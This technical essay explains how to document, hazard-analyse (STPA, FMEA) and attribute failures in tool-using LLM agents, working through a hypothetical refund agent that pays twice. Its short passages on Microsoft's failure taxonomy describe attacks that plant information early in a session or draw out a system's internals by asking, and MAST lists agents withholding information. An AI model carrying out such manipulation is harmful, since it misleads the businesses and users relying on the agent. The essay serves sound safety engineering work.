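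Some versions will remain unknown. Staufer and colleagues use separate labels for different kinds of gap, and the shop could adopt them:

- **None** means that the feature is confirmed to be absent.
- **None found** means that a search turned up no public information.
- **Not applicable** means that the field makes no sense for this system.
- **Unsure** means that the information may exist somewhere.

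A blank cell could mean any of these. If the shop writes "none" for duplicate protection at the payment company when it means "none found", a later reader may build an unnecessary second safeguard. Wrongly recording that the protection exists is worse, because the shop may rely on it.

When the model's version is unknown, the record should give the name the shop requested, the dates and times of the runs, any version label in the replies, and the date the shop asked the supplier for more information. The shop can also rerun a small fixed set of conversations every week. A large change in the results would suggest that the supplier had changed something, but a small change could be chance, and stable results would not prove that the model was the same. The record should therefore state the example's invented failure rate as "45%, measured on 9–11 November", and the shop has weaker grounds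 for relying on that figure as time passes.

### Machine-readable descriptions

Software can check and compare descriptions that follow a fixed format, which helps when a system has hundreds of parts. The most established format is the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and related documentation. According to Erfan and colleagues, the two main standards for these inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, have begun to include AI-specific fields.

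When someone finds a fault in a component, any organisation with a good inventory can check whether it uses that component. An inventory contains much less about how the whole system fails. The shop's inventory would list the library that calls the payment service, but not the rule that drops unanswered calls from the summary.

The AI versions do have fields for technical limitations and safety risks, the ones that Erfan and colleagues found mostly empty. Their tool, from the security organisation OWASP, also gives each record a completeness score out of 100:

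$$\text{score} = P \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{F_i}{N_i}\, W_i$$

For each of five categories, $F_i$ is the number of completed fields, $N_i$ the total number and $W_i$ the category's weight. $P$ lowers the score when important fields are missing. The average score was 54 out of 100, but 20 of the 100 points are for basic structure that the tool generates for every model. The model-card category, which contains the limitations, earned on average about 6 of its 30 points before any penalty. A buyer who sets a minimum score could therefore end up with well-formed files that contain nothing about failure. It would be better to require particular fields and have a person read them.

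An agent card is a small file that lists an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements so that other software can find the agent and send it work. Agent cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Six of the 30 agents in the index supported A2A, all of them business products. A card for the refund worker might list "issue refunds" as a skill. The standard fields don't include how often that skill fails, and the developer of a calling agent couldn't tell from the card whether it was safe to send the same request twice.

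*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that states what a deployed agent may do. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, its target, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny, or escalate to a person. Exceptions list an approver and an expiry date. The shop could write a rule that escalates any refund when an earlier refund attempt on the same order has no recorded result.

That rule would prevent the double refund only if the harness kept a record of unanswered attempts and checked it before each payment. Mavračić's validator checks that a card is complete and consistent, for example that its dates are in order and its rules use permitted effects. A card can pass these checks even if the harness does not enforce its rules, so the shop still has to test the system to find out whether the agent follows them.

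Policy Cards come closer to documenting failure than the other formats do. They must include at least one threshold that counts as a critical failure, and they specify which events to log and how long to keep the logs. The shop could set the threshold at one duplicate refund per month, which would define failure in advance and give an auditor something to check. The card doesn't record whether the agent has ever crossed the threshold, or under which conditions. That information belongs in a failure entry that refers to the card's version.

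### What to publish

The full configuration record is mainly for the shop's own engineers. One sensible reason not to publish all of it is that competitors could copy prompts and orchestration code. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this argument when they proposed model cards, writing that the model details section should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. Of the 30 agents in the index, 23 are fully closed source.

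Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold test results. If the shop publishes that its agent paid twice in 90 of 200 staged conversations, a competitor learns almost nothing about how to build such an agent. The shop may lose customers over the result, but customers have good reason to want information that could change their decision to buy from it.

Security is a better argument for withholding some details, at least temporarily. A dishonest customer who knows the approval limit can claim 99 euros, and one who knows how timeouts lead to second payments may try to cause a timeout. The shop should fix that failure before describing it publicly. Keeping the limit secret offers less protection, since customers can find it by trying a few amounts. Claude Code's index entry also shows that a company can publish a good deal about its controls, including which actions need approval and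 how the product restricts access to files and the network.

The shop can therefore keep one full record and share different parts of it with different readers. A deployer or auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could see the tool permissions, memory rules and known failures. The public version could name the model, the kinds of action the agent takes, the main safeguards and the test results. For files that stay private, the shop can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later receives worker prompt 14 can use the hash to confirm that it matches the one on record, but a reader can't use the hash to judge whether the prompt is any good.

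Voluntary disclosure has achieved little so far. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They suggest that structured reporting requirements may be necessary, and describe the contrast between published capabilities and missing safety evidence as a weaker form of "safety washing". By their own counts, nine agents had published capability benchmarks and five had published internal safety results, which is a modest contrast. Most developers published neither, so a deployer who needs test results for the whole system will probably have to ask for them before signing a contract.

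## Finding failures before deployment with hazard analysis

The refund agent's configuration record lists the rule that drops unanswered calls from the summary and shows that the idempotency key is missing. An engineer could read every row without noticing that together these let the shop pay a refund twice. Hazard analysis can reveal such combinations on paper. An analyst using STPA starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it, while one using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts and works out what happens when each one fails.

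### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. In the first, the people with a stake in the system name what they value, and the analyst turns each value into a loss. Two losses matter most for the refund agent:

- **L-1:** The shop pays a refund that it does not owe.
- **L-2:** A customer does not receive a refund that the shop owes.

L-2 is necessary because an agent that never paid anyone would avoid L-1 perfectly. The analyst then names the hazards and links each to its losses:

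- **H-1:** The system treats a refund as unpaid after the customer has received it. [L-1]
- **H-2:** The system leaves a valid claim unpaid. [L-2]

A full analysis would add other hazards, such as accepting a false claim, but Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten. Each hazard should describe the whole system without naming a component. "The summary omits a payment" is a cause of H-1, and an analyst who writes it down as the hazard will probably examine only the summary. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since "the agent makes an unsafe refund" doesn't specify what to prevent.

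Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that the system must treat every refund the customer has received as paid. Because this can fail, the analyst adds the constraint that the system must still prevent a second payment if it treats a paid refund as unpaid. Neither constraint specifies a solution. If the shop chose a better summary as the solution at this point, it might never consider others.

### Who commands and who informs

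In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who sends commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Each controller decides what to do using its process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. For the worker agent, that picture consists largely of the text the harness puts in its prompt. The refund agent's control structure fits in a table:

| Controller | Command | Recipient | Feedback |
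|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Start or restart, with a summary | Worker | Progress, tool timeouts |
| Worker | Request a refund | Refund tool | Result or timeout |
| Refund tool | Pay | Payment company | Confirmation, if it arrives |
| Employee | Approve or refuse a refund above 100 euros | Refund tool | Order and amount |

Leveson and Thomas point out that the drawing alone can show that a controller lacks the feedback it needs. The worker decides whether to request a refund, but the only information it receives about a payment is the tool's reply. The refund tool adds up the refunds on each order for its price check but never passes the total to the worker. The drawing also raises the question of whether that total includes a payment whose confirmation never arrived, which the configuration record does not specify.

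### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The third step is to take each command and work out when it would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here for two of the commands:

| Type | Worker requests a refund | Orchestrator restarts the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The worker does not request a refund that the shop owes [H-2] | The orchestrator does not restart a worker that stopped during a valid claim [H-2] |
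| Given wrongly | The worker requests a refund that the customer has already received [H-1] | The orchestrator restarts the worker with a summary that omits a completed payment [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | The worker requests a refund while an earlier request for it is still under way [H-1] | The orchestrator restarts the worker before the payment company has replied [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable | Not applicable |

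Duration matters only for commands that continue over time, such as braking. If the shop added a hold that blocked refunds on an order, lifting the hold too soon would go in the last row.

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because the shop can't ban all refund requests, only those made in the wrong circumstances. The context has to describe the actual situation. In "The worker requests a refund when it believes that none has been paid", the worker's belief is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

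An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work. The refund tool's 100-euro limit, for example, would not stop a second payment of 60 euros. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. An analyst who fills in all four rows may still miss unsafe commands, since each type can include several. For instance, a request for 90 euros when the shop owes 60 is also a command "given wrongly".

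### From scenarios to a constraint on the refund tool

In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe command could come about, and how a correct command could still go wrong on its way. At least three scenarios would lead to a second refund for the same lamp:

- **Lost reply.** As in the original story, the restarted worker has no record of the first payment and requests the refund again.
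- **Refund by hand.** An employee refunds the customer through the payment company's website. The customer's original complaint is still in the queue, and the worker pays it because the order records don't show the refund.
- **Automatic resend.** The worker requests the refund once, but the code that connects the tool to the payment company sends the request again after a dropped connection.

If the shop fixed only the summary, the other two could still happen. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors, such as "reply lost", instead of full scenarios, because the analyst can then miss how factors combine.

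Inverting the unsafe command gives a constraint on the worker: it must not request a refund that the customer has already received. The shop can put this in the worker's prompt, but a model may not follow its prompt, and this worker lacks the information to comply. The shop therefore also needs a constraint on a part it can program:

**The refund tool must reject a second payment on the same order unless an employee approves it.**

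The exception addresses H-2. A customer whose order arrives with two broken items may be owed two refunds but would receive only one under a flat ban.

The scenarios also show what the tool must do to enforce this constraint. It must record each attempt before sending it, and if no result is recorded, assume the refund may have been paid. It must also look up the order at the payment company, or it will miss refunds that employees made by hand. A lookup alone isn't enough, since Li's agents found nothing when they checked before the first request had finished. The tool must therefore also send an idempotency key, so that resending a request doesn't cause a second payment. Every attempt at the same claim must use the same key, because a new key after a restart would allow another payment.

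Each scenario can then become a test. The shop's hypothetical trial of 200 conversations tested only the lost reply, so its results don't apply to the other two scenarios.

### The same agent under FMEA

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe FMEA as a bottom-up method. The analyst divides the system into components, gives the function of each, and lists the ways each could fail, with causes and effects. Each failure mode then gets three scores from 1 to 5, which the analyst multiplies into a risk priority number:

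$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

The result ranges from 1 to 125. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Sulaman and colleagues analyzed a car's collision avoidance system and gave the failure of manual braking a severity of 5 because it could cause a crash. They scored occurrence at 4. They also scored detection at 4, because existing reviews and tests had only a 20–39% chance of catching the defect. The priority was therefore 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. Their written definition of the detection scale is the reverse of how they scored it, so anyone who publishes these numbers should state which end means "hard to detect".

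For the refund agent, part of the table could look like this (all scores are invented):

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Service is down | Customers wait | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Payment company | Reply is lost | Worker can't confirm the refund | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Worker | Requests the wrong amount | Shop or customer loses money | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
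| Summary | Omits a confirmed refund | Worker pays again | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Refund tool | Accepts more than 100 euros | Shop may overpay | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The FMEA table gives the shop a useful list of ordinary breakdowns to prepare for and a rough order in which to deal with them. It includes the lost reply, but with a mild effect and a priority of 18. An analyst who traced the lost reply through the summary, the restart and the refund tool would find the second payment and might score it 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, the highest in the table. But the table doesn't require the analyst to trace it that far, because the summary, the restart and the tool all work as specified.

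The shop could also pay twice without any part failing. Suppose the payment company promises a reply within 30 seconds and takes 25 on a busy day, but the orchestrator stops waiting after 20 (the 30 and 25 seconds are invented). Every part has met its specification, so FMEA has no failure mode to list, but the STPA table already has an entry for a restart before the payment company has replied.

Leveson and Thomas attribute this gap to analysing parts separately, which assumes that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system and that there are no feedback loops. Neither assumption holds for the refund agent, since the worker's behaviour depends on the summary and a restart feeds the worker's own incomplete record back to it. Leveson and Thomas give a simpler example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that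 disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On a moving ferry the rental cars disabled themselves even though no part of any car had failed, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

The priority number can mislead even when the table includes the right failure. Sulaman and colleagues scored an attacker posing as one of the car's measuring devices 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection. They consider the product, only 15, misleading for a failure that could make the car unsafe. It is better to read the severity column before sorting by the product.

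### What comparisons of the methods found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from one harmful event through the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven each analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The methods were rotated so that each system was analysed once with every method. The students had two hours per analysis to write safety requirements for the software.

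| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA was significantly more effective than both FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001), but it also took significantly longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

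The experiment is weaker evidence than it might seem from its 21 participants, because each group wrote one joint report per task. That left only nine reports, three for each method. There was also no answer key. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, and the average shares in the first column add up to 100%. A method therefore appears to score higher for listing more requirements, even if they are wrong or repeat each other. The share of requirement types is harder to inflate, and STPA was only 7 points ahead of FMEA on that measure.

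Sulaman and colleagues found less difference between STPA and FMEA. One author had analysed the collision avoidance system with STPA in an earlier study, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* by Sulaman et al., which identified 14 inadequate control commands with what it called a moderate level of effort. Another author then applied FMEA without reviewing those results. The two methods gave similar results and took about the same time, though the time was only estimated afterwards. Because each method had only one analyst, the effects of the method and the analyst cannot be separated. The FMEA in this study also covered software defects and interface errors, which may have brought it closer to STPA.

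Neither study supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA requires fewer resources. Sulaman and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA were done by people who had created STPA or helped to develop it. The independent evidence suggests that STPA finds somewhat more, or about as much, for the same or greater effort. The kind of failure the shop wants to find matters more than the totals. STPA is the better choice for commands that move money, because their worst failures come from combinations of parts that work. FMEA is adequate for outages and broken connections.

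### Applying STPA to agents that use tools

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply an adapted form of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. In their example, there is no attacker and all three tools work. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues.

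The analysis starts with what people value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is one loss, and an email containing private details would cause it. The agent must therefore include only essential details in notifications unless the user agrees to more. A model might not follow that requirement, so Doshi and colleagues turn it into a rule, which software can check, that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. Another rule requires the agent to email every attendee after it changes an event.

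Software outside the model would then intercept each tool call before it runs. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about uncertain or high-stakes ones. The refund tool's constraint works the same way, because it applies regardless of what the worker's prompt contains.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model of the system. They used Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found private data reaching an outside email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They did not test a running agent, and the software to enforce the rules was still to be built. The rules also depend on correct labels. If the appointment were labelled public, the agent could reveal it without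 breaking any rule.

Their version of STPA goes from losses to harmful behaviours without drawing a control structure or applying the four types, which are the steps most likely to reveal timing problems. Their rule requires exactly one email to each attendee, but the email tool could send a message and then time out. A retry would send a second email and break the rule, but without a retry the agent can't be sure that the attendee knows about the change. The refund agent had the same problem, and an analyst who considered "wrong time or order" for each command would have had a good chance of noticing it.

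*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causal factors that a less structured analysis may miss.

### Using a language model as the analyst

Filling in these tables is tedious, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an early case study, applied STPA with ChatGPT to two systems and compared several ways of dividing the work between the person and the model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents an open-source library in which a model drafts unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. A human expert judged the drafts mostly correct and useful, but someone still has to check them for errors.

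*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a model will skip part of the analysis. The paper's tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. For each slot, the model must either describe an unsafe control action or explain why the type doesn't apply. This guarantees that each listed command is checked for all four types. But the model also drafts the list of controllers, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots.

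They ran the tool with five models, all since superseded, on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. When they reran four of the models with different random seeds, each model's count stayed fairly stable. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and the record should include the model's name. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a better analysis, since a list of 183 may contain many duplicates.

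Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, on the grounds that a faulty safety analysis can cause harm too. They treated the model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers, and found hazards such as these:

- nobody logs a call to the model;
- the tool emails a report that still contains errors;
- someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis.

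From this they derived 21 principles for the analysis and 8 for the software around it. When two strong models used the tool to analyse its own design, their combined output matched 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all 8 software principles. A weaker pair matched 12 analysis principles and 3 software principles.

This only weakly supports Tetteh and colleagues' claim that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design, because the prompt already contained all 29 principles and the scoring relied on a keyword search. In another experiment, the weaker pair matched 6 of the 8 software principles when the prompt contained no principles, but only 3 when it contained all of them. An earlier run had suggested the opposite, but Tetteh and colleagues report that its result didn't replicate.

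Their behavioural test is more convincing. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards or excessive confidence. Adding the 21 principles to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The shop could reasonably let a model with such instructions fill in the slots, provided an engineer first checks the control structure against the code. The shop's product description doesn't mention that employees sometimes pay refunds by hand, so a model given only that description could leave those refunds out.

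### Labour, likelihood and unpredictable models

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced the participants to FMEA and STPA and asked for first impressions, so the answers reflect expectations rather than experience. Participants valued the structure of both methods, but many doubted that their companies had the time, skills or incentives to use them. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Their interest in STPA depended on seeing concrete evidence that it worked.

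Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service that had already launched. Doing the analysis before launch "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". One company's account of its own success is limited evidence, but the effort was modest for a large service. The refund agent has only a handful of commands, and the shop could start by analysing the ones that pay out money. The links between losses, hazards and commands also reduce later work, because an engineer who changes the restart rule can use them to find and redo the entries that depend on it.

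The results of a hazard analysis depend heavily on who does it. One participant in Rismani and colleagues' study said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, and others were unsure where to set the system's boundaries. An analyst who leaves employees out of the refund agent's control structure will miss the case where an employee issues a refund by hand. The fourth step, building scenarios, is especially open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps. The shop can also have two people fill in the tables separately and compare them. It should keep the "not applicable" entries and the reasons for them, so that a later reader can see what the analysts considered and rejected.

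STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random the way hardware does, and that people are bad at estimating how likely unusual events are. One of their examples is a type of aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A participant in Rismani and colleagues' study made a similar point about social harms, saying their likelihood could be 10% or 90% for all anyone knows. In such cases, FMEA's occurrence score is a guess, and multiplying it by two other scores obscures that.

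Still, a team with one engineer has to decide what to fix first, and a worst-case list doesn't separate failures that happen daily from those that may never happen. Ranking the entries by the size of the loss helps. The team can also use STPA to decide what to test. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, it can stage each scenario hundreds of times at little cost and measure how often the agent fails.

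The hardest objection is that nobody can fully specify how the model will behave. Participants in Rismani and colleagues' study questioned how either method would work for a language model with no defined application, and found it hard to divide a model into functions. This is a serious problem for FMEA, because a model could produce wrong text in endless ways. It is less serious for STPA, which engineers already use on systems with human operators, because a control structure doesn't assume that anyone obeys a command or makes the right decision. The shop needs to know which refund requests would cause harm, but it doesn't have to predict when the worker will make them, as long as the refund tool can reject them.

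The fourth step works less well, because an analyst may be able to say no more about a cause than "the model misread the customer's message". The method also needs a manageable list of commands. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs any instruction on a computer, and a table for "run an instruction" would be useless until someone divided it by effect, such as deleting files or sending data out. Doshi and colleagues argue for narrow, task-specific agents partly because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to write. They accept that narrower agents would be somewhat less autonomous and useful.

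## Tracing a failure to the parts that produced it

When a customer receives two refunds of 60 euros, the bank statement looks the same in all three scenarios from the hazard analysis: a lost reply, a refund by hand and an automatic resend. An investigator can usually tell which scenario occurred by reading a good trace of the run, but needs an experiment to show which conditions caused the second refund.

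### What to record at each boundary

The refund agent loses information when one part hands over to another, so handovers are the most important thing for the harness to record. A log of only the worker's messages would show an agent granting a valid claim twice, but not that the restarted worker began from a summary that left out the first payment.

| Boundary | What to record | What the double refund would look like |
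|---|---|---|
| Harness to model | The full text sent, including any summary; model version and settings | The restarted worker's text mentions no payment |
| Model to harness | The full reply and any action requested | The worker requests 60 euros twice |
| Conversation to summary | The text before and after; version of the summary prompt | The unanswered call disappears here |
| Orchestrator to worker | The reason for a restart and the run it continues | A timeout led to the second worker |
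| Refund tool to payment company | Each request, with time, amount and any idempotency key; the reply, or a note that none came | Two requests, no key, and no reply to the first |

A lost reply leaves nothing to log, so the harness has to write an entry when it stops waiting. A restart has to carry the identifier of the run it continues, or the two requests end up in separate traces that both look normal. Even a complete trace won't contain a refund that an employee made on the payment company's website. To find that refund, the investigator needs the payment company's list of refunds.

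Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much recording the inputs to each step helps in locating a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, had experts label the step where each run went wrong, and tested whether a model could find it. With full traces, their main method found the step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs to each step, and to 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Naming the responsible component was easier, and accuracy fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. To collect the traces without changing the agents' code, they placed a small program between each system and its model to copy every request and reply.

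### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. A program writes a span, a timed record of one operation, and linked spans form a trace. Its conventions for generative AI give these operations and their fields common names, so one tool can read traces from different products.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. Other fields hold the system instructions and any retrieved documents. Capturing whole runs this way is practical. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) released 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces, each covering one full run of a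 research assistant.

For the refund agent, the tool spans would show both requests and their times. But the agent document has no span type for writing a summary or restarting a worker, so the shop would have to add its own. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes tool definitions opt-in, so unless the shop turns them on, the trace may not show that the refund tool lacks a field for an idempotency key.

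The conventions are still marked "in development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new format for chat history. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier keeps writing the old format by default, so two products that both support OpenTelemetry may record different fields. The shop should record which version of the conventions it uses with the rest of its configuration.

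### Shared labels for failures

An engineer who reads many traces starts to recognise the same problems. The best-known attempt to name them is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read 150 traces from systems of several agents, named the problems as they found them, and sorted these into 14 failure modes:

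| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against stated reasoning |
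| Task verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

Annotators who labelled the same traces reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model reached 0.77. The experts had revised the definitions to settle their disagreements, so people new to the list may agree less often.

Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. ChatDev originally failed on 75% of a set of programming tasks. One redesign lowered the failure rate to 65.6% and another to 59.4%. These percentages require a test of at least 32 tasks. If there were exactly 32, the redesigns led to three and five fewer failures, and chance could account for some of the improvement.

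The improvement shows that design matters, but it doesn't confirm that the labels are correct. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that the experiments changed whole systems, while the labels still came from reading finished runs. MAST's verification failures also often appear in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run isn't enough to explain the failure.

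The double refund would get at least three MAST labels: lost history for the summary, a repeated step for the second request, and incomplete checks for the refund tool. None of these labels identifies the lost reply or the missing idempotency key. The "repeated step" label would also apply if a worker ignored a clear record of the first payment, but that failure would need a different repair. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar symptoms can have different causes.

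Failure labels designed for one kind of system also fit other kinds poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that keep their own private context. Three MAST modes, including lost history and repeated steps, don't arise in these systems. Some of the failures the paper lists, such as a capability that other agents never discover, have no counterpart in MAST.

Microsoft's taxonomy focuses much more on attackers. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft products to find weaknesses, compiled the first version from internal tests and interviews with outside developers, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The taxonomy divides failures into security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, and safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from older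 ones, such as bias, that matter more in agents.

After a year of attacks on deployed systems, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes to the taxonomy. In "session context contamination", for example, an attacker plants information early in a session to bias later steps. None of the seven fits an accidental double refund. A customer trying to get a double refund on purpose might first exploit another of the new modes, "capability disclosure", to learn how the shop handles timeouts. Microsoft's testers often got such details by asking the system.

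Microsoft recommends asking of each failure mode whether it can occur in a given system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. Shared labels are useful for this kind of review and for counting failures. If "repeated step" failures double after a release, the release is worth investigating whatever the mechanism. Labels become a problem when someone records one as the cause and stops investigating.

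### How well people and models find the responsible step

Reading traces is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In automated failure attribution, a model reads the trace of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a step $t$ a decisive error if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

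$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, $\tau$ is the original run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, which they discussed until everyone agreed.

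With the best method for each task, GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for identifying agents, and going through the log step by step usually worked best for identifying steps. On the short runs, the whole-log method found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

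Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of Who&When's short traces, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at naming the step in the long traces, which average 29 steps, with 39%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long traces. All the long-trace percentages are multiples of 1/28, so they probably rest on 28 traces, in which case Opus 4.8 named the right step in just one more trace than Opus 5.

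Specialised methods are also improving. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map how information passed between steps and trace the error back from the final answer. The model then considers up to four candidates and judges which repair would have saved the run. This method beat the previous best at identifying the step that caused the failure, by 3.45 points on the long traces and 4.40 on the short ones.

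A model can therefore help an engineer decide which part of a system to examine first, but on long traces it still gets the step wrong more often than right. It may be more useful for analyzing many failures together. Even with GPT-4o, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made decisive errors most often. The shop could use a model this way to sort a month of failed conversations and have an engineer read the ones that involve money.

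### Whether a single responsible step exists

These accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset called MP-Bench, for which three experienced engineers reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they considered responsible for a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one engineer. Some of this disagreement may reflect how strict each engineer was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. But people can also disagree about what the agents should have done. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

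Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely before any discussion, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their rule was that a later checker is responsible if it was supposed to catch an error and missed it. Who&When instead attributes the failure to the earliest decisive error. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through, the verifier is responsible under the first rule and the agent that invented the fact is responsible under the second, even if everyone agrees about what happened. Close agreement therefore partly shows that annotators followed the same rule.

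Some methods define a failure as having a single root cause. In *ReCast* (2026), the root-cause step is "unique by definition" and only a model's actions can be candidates, so the refund tool's acceptance of a repeated request could never count as the root cause.

The idea of one decisive correction also works poorly when causes combine. If a failure needs two conditions, removing either one prevents it, and choosing the earlier as decisive is just a convention. When either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so the run has no decisive error. For example, if the worker requests a refund twice and the connecting code also resends the first request, repairing only one of these faults still leaves the customer overpaid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a further case, "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from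 many individually reasonable actions. Investigators can then attribute the harm only to the participating agents together.

### Rerunning a failure with one thing changed

Most attribution methods define a cause by what would have happened otherwise, then decide the matter by reading the transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that researchers should carry out the change and see. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does so in four steps:

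1. Repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step, and check that every result matches the original exactly.
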